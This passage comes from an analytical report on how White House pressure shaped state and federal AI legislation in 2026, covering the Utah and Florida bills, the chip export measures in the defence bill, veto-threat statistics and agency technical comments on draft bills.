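Some accounts put the memo and Snider's motion in the wrong order. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before the motion. PRIA's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), dates the motion a week before the memo, and KUER also reports that the bill had been stuck since early February. The timeline also includes Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which the Better Utah Institute tracked.

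| Date in 2026 | HB 286 | Fiefia's chatbot bill |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Committee approves it 8–0 | – |
| About 1 February | White House calls to Fiefia begin | Introduced on 2 February |
| 5 February | House postpones it | – |
| 12 February | White House sends its memo | Committee approves it 8–1 |
| 20 February | Still on hold | House passes it 68–1 |
| 3 March | Returns to the Rules Committee | – |
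| 5 March | – | Fails in the Senate |
| 6 March | House files it among bills not passed | – |

The memo can't have caused the postponement on 5 February, although the earlier calls might have. The memo more likely kept the bill on hold. House leaders had four weeks to bring it back, but they had little reason to spend time on it once the White House had asked the Senate's majority leader to oppose it.

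The best comparison for HB 286 is the chatbot bill, which had the same sponsor and went through the House in the same weeks. The House passed the chatbot bill 68 to 1 eight days after the memo, so members were still willing to regulate AI and had not turned against Fiefia. Cullimore, who received the White House memo, was the chatbot bill's floor sponsor. Utah also enacted HB 276, on fake intimate images and the labelling of digital content, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). HB 286, which the White House had singled out, never reached a final vote.

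The comparison has a weakness, because HB 286 was also the only one of the three aimed mainly at frontier developers. Deseret News (2026) reported that some of Utah's leading AI policy experts had worried in January that Fiefia's proposals might slow progress and bring the state into conflict with the administration. House leaders may have shared that concern before any official called. They also couldn't know what the bill might cost the state, since the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was not due until 11 March, after the House had given up on HB 286.

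Supporters blamed the White House. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center said the memo had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). She had an interest in that explanation, but Speaker Schultz's response also suggests that the pressure mattered. He said legislators would keep studying the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns. A year earlier he had signed the letter against a federal moratorium, so he did not generally believe states should leave AI regulation to the federal government.

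White House pressure is therefore probably why the bill failed, and the private calls may have mattered more than the memo. The high failure rate of state bills is a poor explanation, because this one had a unanimous committee vote and a place on the floor calendar, which gave it a much better chance than the average bill.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over children's use of AI, stop state offices from using Chinese AI tools, and limit the use of people's names and images without their consent. It was a consumer protection bill rather than a frontier AI bill.

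The Florida Senate overwhelmingly passed the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" in early March 2026, but the House did not act on it. The House version, HB 1395, had not received a committee hearing by 20 February, three weeks before the session ended, according to ClickOrlando's *'Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights' frozen in Florida House* (2026).

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported in February that the White House had contacted House Speaker Daniel Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not establish when the contact began. Perez told reporters that the federal government should deal with AI and had "first dibs" on the subject.

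DeSantis tried again by putting AI on the agenda of a special session in April. Days before it opened, he asked why House members were "siding with big tech against the people of this state", as quoted in Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026). The Senate passed the bill again, almost unanimously. Perez refused to take it up because nobody had filed an AI bill before the session began, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*.

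Perez had at least two reasons of his own to block the bill. He said AI was a federal matter, and he had long feuded with DeSantis. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the House under Perez opposed most of the governor's ideas. A bill closely identified with DeSantis would have had trouble passing there even without White House opposition.

Perez's view of AI may not have been entirely fixed. In December 2025 he had House committee leaders examine the subject, according to the News Service of Florida's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*. He had little reason to do that if he was certain that states should stay out of AI. His view may have become firmer after Trump signed his order that month. But this is only slight evidence that he changed his mind, because the committees may just have been gathering information.

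Perez would probably have acted much the same without the White House's contact. The contact may have made his refusal easier to defend, since he could present it as loyalty to the president and not as part of a quarrel with the governor. Trump's public position may have influenced House members more than any phone call, because they could defer to it without being asked. The case for White House influence is much stronger in Utah, where the House was advancing Fiefia's other AI bill and Schultz had no comparable feud.

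### States that legislated anyway

ABC News reported in June that state lawmakers were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. New York and Connecticut were among the states regulating it. Governor Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it, warning of a fragmented system of state rules. The administration made much the same complaint in its order.

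Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. It requires audits, while Utah's HB 286 had no comparable requirement, and the maximum fines in the two bills were the same. White House pressure had helped to stop the milder bill in Utah, a Republican state, five months before SB 315 became law in Illinois, a Democratic state.

Illinois passed its law even though the Justice Department could challenge the reporting duties as compelled speech and the Commerce Department could treat the law as onerous. But Pritzker, a Democrat, had little to fear from Trump's opposition in a primary and could expect some of his voters to approve of defying the president. The audits also don't start until 2028, which gives a court or Congress time to decide whether the law stands before companies have to hire an auditor.

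### Whether the pressure depends on party

By March 2026, AI bills were stalling in Republican-led states while the White House pressed for a national standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Utah and Texas had both passed rules for AI companies before the order, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't fully explain why the bills stalled.

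The comparison between parties is still unfair in two ways. Democratic legislators were probably already more willing to regulate AI, and many would have done so under any president. The administration also used different methods in different states, calling legislative leaders in Utah and Florida but challenging laws in Colorado and Minnesota in court. Nobody knows how an Illinois committee chair would have responded to a memo like the one sent to Utah, though it seems very unlikely to have helped the administration.

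White House officials could also choose whom to contact, and they had the most to gain from contacting leaders who were likely to listen. Perez already agreed with them. Both known interventions were followed by a bill's failure, which may therefore make the method look more reliable than it is.

Republicans did not always follow the White House. Cox defended his state's right to regulate, the Florida Senate passed DeSantis's bill twice, and DeSantis openly attacked the White House. But in both states, a few leaders who controlled the House calendar were enough to keep a bill from a vote, so the White House did not need to persuade most Republicans.

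Virginia's Democrats controlled the state government in 2026 and still postponed AI bills, partly because of the threat to broadband funds. Party seems to matter most for informal pressure, such as calls and memos, and much less for threats to funding, although one Democratic example isn't enough to predict how other states would respond.

After opposing the White House, Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state Senate in June, beating a sitting senator by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast. Other issues may have decided the race, but legislators who feared that the president's opposition would cost them a primary now have a counterexample. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the 2027 session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

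The White House will have fewer friendly state leaders to call that year. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Democrats also gained the attorney general's office in states including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general usually defend state laws in court, so a federal lawsuit against one of those states may meet more resistance. Utah remains the better test of party loyalty, because its Republican leaders will have to decide again whether Fiefia's bill gets a vote.

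## White House opposition to AI bills in Congress

President Trump can veto bills from Congress, but so far he has influenced federal AI bills mostly through what his officials and allies did before any final vote. The best evidence concerns chips. In 2025 negotiators dropped a limit on chip exports from the yearly defence bill after the White House backed Nvidia's campaign against it. In 2026 negotiators agreed to keep three such measures. No frontier AI bill has come as close to becoming federal law, so the evidence on those bills is thinner and is mostly statements by Trump and Republican leaders.

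### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to give American companies a chance to buy advanced AI chips before sellers could ship them to China. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Eastland reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "detrimental" to the United States but told Banks he did not recall saying so.

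The White House had its own reason to want the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. In December 2025, the month Congress finished the bill, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. A rule in January made the H200 eligible for case-by-case export licences, with a 25 percent tariff (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The GAIN AI Act would probably have given American buyers priority for the chips that Trump had just decided to let China buy.

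The defence bill that Trump signed that year still wrote into law limits on American investment in Chinese technology, including AI systems and semiconductors, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Those limits built on rules the Treasury was already enforcing, whereas the GAIN AI Act conflicted with a new policy. This suggests that the White House objected more to the act's effect on chip sales than to legislation on China in general.

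Nvidia and the White House wanted the same result, so it is hard to tell which of them brought it about. Negotiators might have dropped the measure even if only Nvidia had opposed it. The 2026 bills offer a little evidence, because Nvidia lobbied again but got less support from the administration.

### Three chip bills in 2026

Banks's next attempt became the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling China any chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200. It also aims to stop Chinese AI firms from using such chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking exported chips, to make them harder for smugglers to divert. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands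 and Japan, and the administration would then have to apply US controls to foreign toolmakers.

None of the three chip bills was in the defence bill that the House passed in July. Members rejected the first rules for debating the defence bill by 198 to 224, and three weeks later they passed the bill by only 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate did not pass a version, because a motion to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. An amendment to the Senate's version contained all three chip bills, according to *Trump dan Kongres AS Bersitegang Soal Ekspor Cip Nvidia* (2026), an Indonesian newspaper article that relays reporting by The Hill. Staff of the two armed services committees then had to negotiate a compromise between a House bill without chip limits and a Senate bill that had never reached the floor.

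The administration's position shifted during the year. In its July statement on the House bill, the Office of Management and Budget thanked the committee for limiting "problematic provisions" that would restrict the administration's ability to operate. Chip controls fit that description, although the office did not name them. As a security measure, it asked Congress to widen the powers of the government committee that reviews foreign investment. By August the White House opposed all three chip bills, as Semafor reported. In late September Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, were pressing the White House and the Commerce Department to have the provisions removed or softened, according to a Politico report that Mills summarises.

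That kind of campaign had succeeded in 2025. In November 2026, however, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said the White House had added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act on access through overseas data centres. Officials had also given technical comments on the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. A Senate aide said the administration had given several rounds of feedback on the Chip Security Act. At the end of the month, the administration still had no official position on any of the three bills.

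Both supporters and opponents of a bill can offer technical comments on it. An official who expects the bill to pass will want workable definitions and deadlines, while one who wants to weaken it can present exceptions as technical corrections. Supplying a new provision is stronger evidence that an official accepts the bill, especially when the provision makes the bill stricter, as the one on overseas data centres apparently did. The White House was at least preparing for the AI OVERWATCH Act to become law.

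On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include all three bills in the final package. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. As of early December, the bills were likely to become law and the White House had not publicly threatened a veto over the chip provisions, but negotiators had not released the text and neither chamber had voted on it.

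Two important details were also unclear from public accounts. Lau and colleagues described an updated AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland, writing a few days later, described a ban of at least 18 months. If both accounts are accurate, the negotiators made a much larger concession than the one they gave chipmaking equipment makers. Earlier versions would also have let Congress review export licences and block some sales. Eastland does not mention that power, which would limit the president more than the ban because it would apply to future decisions.

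### What changed between the two years

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts |
| Conflict with the president's policy | Direct, since he was opening sales of the H200 | Smaller, since he already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China |
| Lobbying against | Nvidia | Nvidia and AMD |
| White House | Backed removal | Opposed in August, supplied text by November, never endorsed |
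| Events during final talks | Agreement to allow H200 sales | Election defeat for Republicans and the Nvidia scandal |
| Result | Removed | Cleared for the final bill; passage pending in early December |

The content of the bills explains part of the difference. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the main ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would put his stated policy into law. The ban apparently would not cover the H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its own rule against Chinese firms renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. In the bargaining model's terms, the administration had moved the status quo towards the bill, so Trump had less to lose by signing, though he would still lose the freedom to change his mind.

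Nvidia also had less at stake in China than before. It told investors to expect no revenue from the country and said it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips there. Mills cites a forecast by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026. But the company was still lobbying hard in September, so it evidently thought the market was worth defending.

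The scandal that overtook Nvidia that autumn probably had a larger effect. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials regarded a woman close to Huang as a Chinese asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company already suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang admitted an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and he returned on 23 November.

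Trump's intervention made it harder for Republicans to defend Nvidia and easier for them to oppose him. The L.A. Times' *Nvidia scandal widens rift between Trump and GOP* (2026) reported that no Republican in Congress had defended Huang's reinstatement by the following day. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Iron Grip on the GOP Is Weakening on Capitol Hill*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reported that at the December hearing even close allies of the president attacked Huang, and Republicans joined Democrats in voting to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he refused to testify.

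The scandal also weakened the case for leaving export decisions to the executive, because it gave legislators who might have accepted the president's assurance a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would act on it. Licensing records that Mast released in November showed that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved action on chip sales three times while Lutnick delayed it. Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*, which retells that report, dates the approvals to May, August and 5 November.

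Republicans lost both chambers in the election of 3 November but kept control until January, so the same people were still negotiating the defence bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that unfinished bills expire on 3 January and that work would start again under Democratic committee leaders. For Trump and Nvidia, the election therefore changed the alternative to these three measures from a defence bill without chip limits to one that Democrats would write after months of investigating Nvidia.

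The effects of the election and the scandal cannot be separated, because the New York Times story appeared only five days before the vote. Neither can explain how the three bills got into the Senate's version, because that happened months earlier, and the bills already had strong sponsors in both parties. The scandal probably best explains why Republican leaders let the bills through almost intact, and the bills' content best explains why Trump did not publicly threaten a veto. The administration's softer stance was partly a result of these other changes, so it is not a separate cause of equal weight.

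Nvidia's lobbying failed in 2026, when White House support was doubtful, which suggests that this support was important to its success in 2025. The evidence is modest, because Nvidia was also in much worse standing in 2026.

Trump could still veto the defence bill. If Congress sent it to him on 23 December or later, the congressional term would end before his ten days to act on it ran out, and he could use a pocket veto. But Democrats would then write the replacement. He would also be rejecting a bill that authorises about $1.14 trillion for national defence to protect sales that he says he does not want.

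### What the White House said it would accept

Before Congress had a bill to vote on, the administration set out its position on frontier developers in its March 2026 recommendations for a national AI law that would preempt some state laws. The recommendations were closer to an opening offer than to a veto threat, because they listed general aims that Trump could depart from later without consequence. Legislators can learn from them what he would like, but in the bargaining models it is more useful to know what he would refuse. A sponsor who wants yearly audits of developers, for example, can't tell from them whether Trump would sign a bill that included audits in exchange for preemption.

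Preemption is the obvious basis for a bargain between the administration and supporters of AI regulation. Trump wants to displace state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate showed little support for doing so without replacing them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to pair preemption with federal duties on developers, first in their draft of the broad Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and then in the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. This approach would give the administration the single national rule it wants while making that rule binding, as supporters of regulation want.

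After the election, Trahan began to change that bargain by making the federal rules a minimum standard. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would also broaden the duty to report safety incidents. Developers would face new rules on disclosure and audits when they use AI to create further AI models largely without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

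The rewrite removes most of what Trump stood to gain by signing the bill. The original version would have freed developers from New York's reporting rules and the audits due in Illinois from 2028. The new version leaves those state laws in place and adds federal duties. It is probably better for people who want strict rules, but Trump is more likely to veto it, and the loss of its Republican sponsor makes an override harder.

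Trump has shown that he will sign a law that imposes duties on AI companies if it also contains something he wants. On 3 December 2026 he approved a law to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Under the law, regulators will require new data centres to have plans to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own power sources, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). The technology industry welcomed the law because it also makes data centres easier to build. Paying for electricity is very different from submitting a model to an audit, but the bargain has the same form as the one in the original FRONTIER Act.

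### The September accord

In September 2026, Trump dismissed calls for guardrails on AI, saying that the United States would not "put on brakes for AI". He also rejected international rules and joint safety arrangements with China. He did not threaten any particular bill, so sponsors could not tell from his remarks which duties would lead to a veto.

On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. Roll Call (2026) gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and commits it to specific steps, which House Speaker Mike Johnson described as strong internal controls with internal and external review. Asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

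A voluntary accord can weaken support for a bill without anyone opposing the bill directly. If legislators believe that companies will now check their models properly, they see less need for a law. Johnson used the accord this way when he stood outside the White House, praised the industry's principles and promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but did not commit to any legislation.

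However, the accord that Trump signed also includes a sentence that supporters of regulation can use: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Having signed it, Trump will find it harder to argue that a law requiring the same steps is wrong in principle. He can still say that the time has not come, since the accord gives no date or condition for codifying them. A sponsor who wanted to test him could write a bill that contains only the accord's steps and makes them enforceable.

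### Whether Republican leaders held bills back for him

Earlier on the day of the White House meeting, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a frontier AI bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

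One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. The bill did not yet have a number, and Warner could hardly have expected the Senate to pass it that afternoon without a hearing or debate. He was more likely trying to make Republicans oppose it publicly while the president had lunch with the executives.

Cruz gave his own reasons. He thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating in haste. These views closely match the administration's, but he has held similar ones for years, so his refusal as committee chairman to move the bill is poor evidence that the president influenced him.

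Cruz also said that he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. That two Republican leaders were working on such a bill in the month that Trump was dismissing guardrails suggests that they were not simply carrying out his wishes. They may have wanted to be seen doing something, but they could also have been preparing a version with preemption that he would accept, which would be an anticipatory concession rather than obedience.

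The election calendar is another explanation for the lack of progress. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that unless a catastrophe happened first, Congress should take up the issue after the election. Once Democrats had won, they had less reason to hurry, because a bill passed in December would have needed the approval of Republican leaders in both chambers, and by waiting a few weeks Democrats could write their own. Trahan's decision to rework the FRONTIER Act in November fits this explanation.

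Chip exports are the best comparison. By the end of November, Johnson and Thune both supported stronger controls, although the administration still had no official position. Republican leaders were therefore willing to move ahead of Trump when enough of their members wanted to. They had done much less on chips in the summer, when Trump was more popular with his party and his officials opposed the bills. This is consistent with Republican leaders deferring to him less after the election.

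Trump's position probably strengthened Johnson and Cruz's existing reluctance, but this evidence does not show that he stopped a frontier AI bill they would otherwise have passed. His position may have mattered more to ordinary Republican members, who could see that supporting a strict bill would annoy the president and get them nothing, because their leaders were unlikely to schedule a vote. This effect is very hard to measure because members who never speak up leave no record.

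### The new Congress and the override

From 3 January 2027, Republican leaders will no longer control which bills get a vote. The Wall Street Journal gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats, as do Lau and colleagues, whose House figures of at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans leave three seats unaccounted for. The table assumes that every member votes and that the Democrats vote together.

| Chamber | Democratic seats | Republicans needed to pass a bill | Republicans needed to override a veto |
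|---|---|---|---|
| House | At least 259 | None | 31, or 28 if Democrats hold all three remaining seats |
| Senate | 56 | 4, to end debate | 11 |

An override would be harder in the Senate, where it would take 11 Republicans, or a quarter of them, than in the House, where it would take 31, or about 18 percent. Trump's veto matters most when four to 10 Republican senators support a frontier AI bill, because the bill can then pass and he alone decides whether it becomes law. A bill with fewer than four Republican senators would normally never reach him, and he could not stop a bill that had 11 or more and enough votes in the House.

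Republican senators who do not want to vote against Trump could help less visibly by being absent. If nine stayed away, an override would take 61 votes instead of 67, and Democrats would need five Republican votes instead of 11. This would require cooperation from 14 Republicans in total, but nine of them would not have to vote against the president.

Some Republicans have taken positions that could lead them to support a frontier AI bill. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called in September for mandatory testing of models before release and said he would propose making AI firms liable for harm. In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily for more than half of voters. None of these lawmakers has promised to vote to override a veto, which is a much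 more serious break with a president than giving a speech or joining a caucus.

Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told the Wall Street Journal that he could imagine a veto-proof majority against Trump's tariffs on Canada. But many Republicans have disagreed with Trump on trade for years, and Tillis is retiring in January. Mitch McConnell is retiring too, and Susan Collins lost her race. All three have broken with Trump before, so the remaining Republicans may be more loyal to him on average, even if the election has frightened some of them.

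Override votes will also be easiest to find for the bills Trump is least likely to veto. A bill from Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar that replaced state laws with a moderate federal standard might attract dozens of Republicans, but Trump might well sign it. Trahan's rewritten bill would keep the stricter state laws, which is a good reason for Trump to veto it and for Republicans to uphold the veto. The chip bills avoided this problem because Republicans saw them as a matter of security against China. Sponsors of a frontier AI bill could try the same argument, but Cruz and the administration already cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate American developers.

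For that reason, the defence bill may be a better route than an override. Democratic chairs will write the next one, starting from the budget request the president is due to send in February 2027. They could attach a frontier AI measure, but Republican senators whose votes they need could insist on removing it before agreeing to the bill. A limited provision, such as testing for models the military buys, would probably be easier to keep in the bill than a full set of duties on developers.

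## Opposition from staff and agencies

Officials commented on the chip bills of 2026 and even supplied new text, but the administration took no official position on any of them. Legislators who receive such input have to judge whether the president agrees with it. Advisers who threaten a veto can't issue one themselves, but their threat carries the president's authority, unlike an official's technical comment on a draft.

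### Which messages speak for the executive

A veto threat attributed to the president's advisers is staff opposition only in its wording. Kernell found that the White House approves such threats and decides whether to name the president or his advisers.

An agency's letter also gives the administration's position, because the budget office has to clear it. But unless the letter includes a veto threat, legislators can't tell from it what the president would do with the bill.

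Some officials avoid clearance by phoning legislators directly. For *Agencies as Legislators*, Shobe interviewed 54 agency staff who worked on legislation. One of them, quoted in Walker's *Legislating in the Shadows* (2016), said that policy advice had to pass through more levels of bureaucracy and that the way around them was to "pick up the phone". A legislator who takes such a call can't be sure that anyone else in the administration shares the caller's opinion. The calls to Utah's Doug Fiefia carried more weight because they came from the White House, which later confirmed its opposition in a memo.

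Agencies also give Congress technical comments on draft bills. The budget office does not have to clear these comments, according to *Technical Assistance by Federal Agencies in the Legislative Process* (2015), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure. Agencies normally attach a disclaimer. In one that Walker quotes, the agency describes its help as "not intended to reflect the viewpoint or policies of any element of the Agency".

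| Message | Who approves it | What it commits the executive to |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' threat | White House | Opposition, though the president can still sign |
| Cleared agency letter | Budget office, after consulting other agencies | The stated position, but no veto unless the letter threatens one |
| An official's own lobbying | Possibly nobody | Nothing |
| Technical comments | The agency, usually without the budget office | Nothing |

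### Threats from presidents and from their advisers

The Congressional Research Service recorded what happened after each written veto threat under Bush and Obama, except threats against spending bills. The table shows the combined totals for the two presidents.

| Who made the threat | Threats | Bill never reached the president | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 24 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
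| Bush's advisers | 94 | 77 | 16 | 1 |
| Obama | 43 | 34 | 4 | 5 |
| Obama's advisers | 186 | 167 | 17 | 2 |
| Both presidents | 67 | 50 | 5 | 12 |
| Both sets of advisers | 280 | 244 | 33 | 3 |

The Service gives 279 advisers' threats in one passage, but the outcomes it lists add up to 280.

Among bills that reached the president, a veto followed 12 of 17 presidential veto threats (70.6 percent) but only three of 36 veto threats from advisers (8.3 percent).

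The other 33 threats from advisers were not necessarily bluffs, because Congress may have removed what the administration objected to before the president signed. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration supported House passage of the yearly defence bill but warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto if the final text kept one provision. Advisers made 93 percent of the Bush administration's threats against parts of bills and 94 percent of the Obama administration's. The Service did not compare versions of the bills, so its figures do not show how many of the 33 signatures followed a concession.

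Concessions on single provisions are only part of the explanation. The Service's percentages imply that about three-quarters of the advisers' threats were against a whole bill, and deleting one section would seldom have resolved those objections.

Bills that never reached the president show the opposite pattern. They account for 87 percent of the advisers' threats and 75 percent of the presidential ones, and the gap appears under both presidents. These figures don't show that advisers' threats are better at stopping bills.

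Presidents and their advisers probably threatened different kinds of bills. Suppose the House passes 100 bills that the president dislikes. The Senate will ignore 80 of them and pass half of the other 20, whatever the White House does. If the president threatens those 20 in his own name and leaves the 80 to his advisers, all the bills his advisers threatened will die, compared with half of those he threatened. The advisers' threats would look twice as effective, even though no threat had changed the outcome.

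Many bills in the Service's data had similarly poor prospects. The Obama administration issued 117 of its 229 threats in the four years when Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate. Democratic senators had reasons besides the threats to ignore Republican bills from the House.

The Service suggests that advisers' threats may seem more effective because administrations issue more of them. But more threats would increase the number of threatened bills that die, not the share, unless the extra threats were against weaker bills. The Service also suggests, more convincingly, that Congress may see a political advantage in passing a bill that the president has personally promised to veto, as in the blame model.

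The figures also count statements rather than bills. The Service says elsewhere in its report that each president vetoed four bills after threatening them in his own name, so the 12 vetoes in the table apparently concern only eight bills. If the five signatures were on five different bills, the veto rate per bill would be about 62 percent instead of 70.6 percent. Similarly, a bill that drew an advisers' threat in each chamber and then died would count as two failures.

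The Service did not check whether a bill's text was added to other bills, so it would count a formal threat against the AI OVERWATCH Act as a success even if the act's text became law in the defence bill.

The comparison is therefore useful mainly for predicting what a president will do with a bill that Congress has passed. If the administration says in a statement of administration policy that advisers would recommend vetoing a frontier AI bill because of its audits, the sponsor has good reason to offer changes to the audits. The figures are much less useful for predicting whether the threat will stop the bill in Congress.

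### Technical comments on drafts

Agencies often see a bill long before the White House would consider threatening to veto it. For a 2015 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Walker spent more than 60 hours interviewing officials at about 20 agencies, then surveyed the participating agencies anonymously. The officials generally agreed that their agencies had commented on drafts of nearly all the new laws that directly affected them.

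Typically, a congressional staff member sends the agency a draft before the bill is introduced and expects the exchange to stay confidential. The agency's legislative affairs office, which political appointees usually run, passes the draft to lawyers and subject experts. They may answer by phone, write a memo or edit the text directly. Agencies are supposed to tell the budget office about this help, but Walker found that they generally didn't and that the budget office didn't ask. An agency could therefore help improve an AI bill that the president's staff would oppose if they knew about it.

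The line between technical help and policy advice is unclear. For *Reading the TA leaves*, Patarino, Apter and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had taken part in the process. They distinguish three kinds of comments: whether a bill would achieve its aim, whether the agency could carry it out, and whether it fits the administration's priorities. They warn that officials who dislike a bill's goal may let this affect their other comments.

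If a frontier AI bill required the Commerce Department to check developers' safety tests, an official might object that the department has too few engineers. That could be true and still be a polite way of opposing the bill. The sponsor could find out whether the shortage is the real obstacle by offering to fund more engineers and seeing whether the official drops the objection.

All the agencies in Walker's survey agreed, at least somewhat, that congressional staff who ask for technical help often really want to know the agency's position on the bill. One official explained that staff can more easily persuade a legislator to support a bill if they can say that the agency has worked on it or has no objection. By the same reasoning, a sceptical reply could discourage a sponsor even if it carried the usual disclaimer.

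Among the officials Shobe interviewed, 96 percent said that Congress always or often accepts technical comments. This figure isn't directly comparable to the record of veto threats, because most technical comments probably correct mistakes or point out conflicts with existing law, and a sponsor gives up little by accepting them. Shobe and Walker also asked only the agencies, which may overestimate their own influence. *Contextualizing Shadow Conversations*, a published reply to Walker, describes his findings as "one side of the drafting conversation", a limitation he acknowledges.

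Agencies also use technical comments to protect their own powers. Several officials told Walker that they tried to preserve "flexibility" in the law, and a few did this by asking for broad wording. An agency that expected to enforce a frontier AI bill might therefore ask for the power to change the computing threshold as technology improves. That could lead to stricter rules for developers, so not every agency comment should be treated as opposition.

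Agencies answer almost every request for help, partly because a bill they dislike may pass anyway and would do more damage if Congress drafted it badly. But one official told Shobe that a department would not try to improve a bill it hated because "it can't be fixed". The White House similarly called Utah's bill "unfixable". About half of the officials Shobe surveyed said that they often or always dealt differently with staff from the party opposed to the president.

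A slow answer from an agency can also hurt a bill. Interviewees told Patarino and colleagues that agencies generally take three weeks to three months to respond, although they can reply within days if they prioritise a request. Bringing in the budget office can add weeks. A sponsor trying to add an AI provision to the defence bill in its final weeks might have to go ahead without advice or give up. There is no clear evidence that agencies delay on purpose, and staff shortages would explain many late replies.

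Early comments probably have the most influence. In Walker's survey, 60 percent of respondents said it often matters to Congress whether they comment before a bill is introduced. One official told Shobe that after a committee has rewritten a bill, an agency has to push hard to get any change. But changes made in response to early comments, like other concessions in a first draft, leave almost no public evidence.

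### Costs and California's suspense file

State agencies can influence a bill by estimating what it would cost. In California, the Department of Finance makes these estimates for the governor's administration. The California Department of Technology announced in *California will use GenAI to accelerate legislative bill analysis* (2025) that Finance would use generative AI to help.

Finance also takes positions on bills, and in August 2026 it opposed AB 1776, an antitrust bill, just before the Senate Appropriations Committee was due to vote. CalChamber's *Budget Writers* (2026) quotes Finance's analysts: "Finance is opposed to this bill because it results in significant new state costs". They called the main cost "unknown but potentially significant". Legislators amended the bill before the committee voted, and CalChamber continued to oppose it afterwards, so the bill apparently survived the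 vote despite Finance's opposition.

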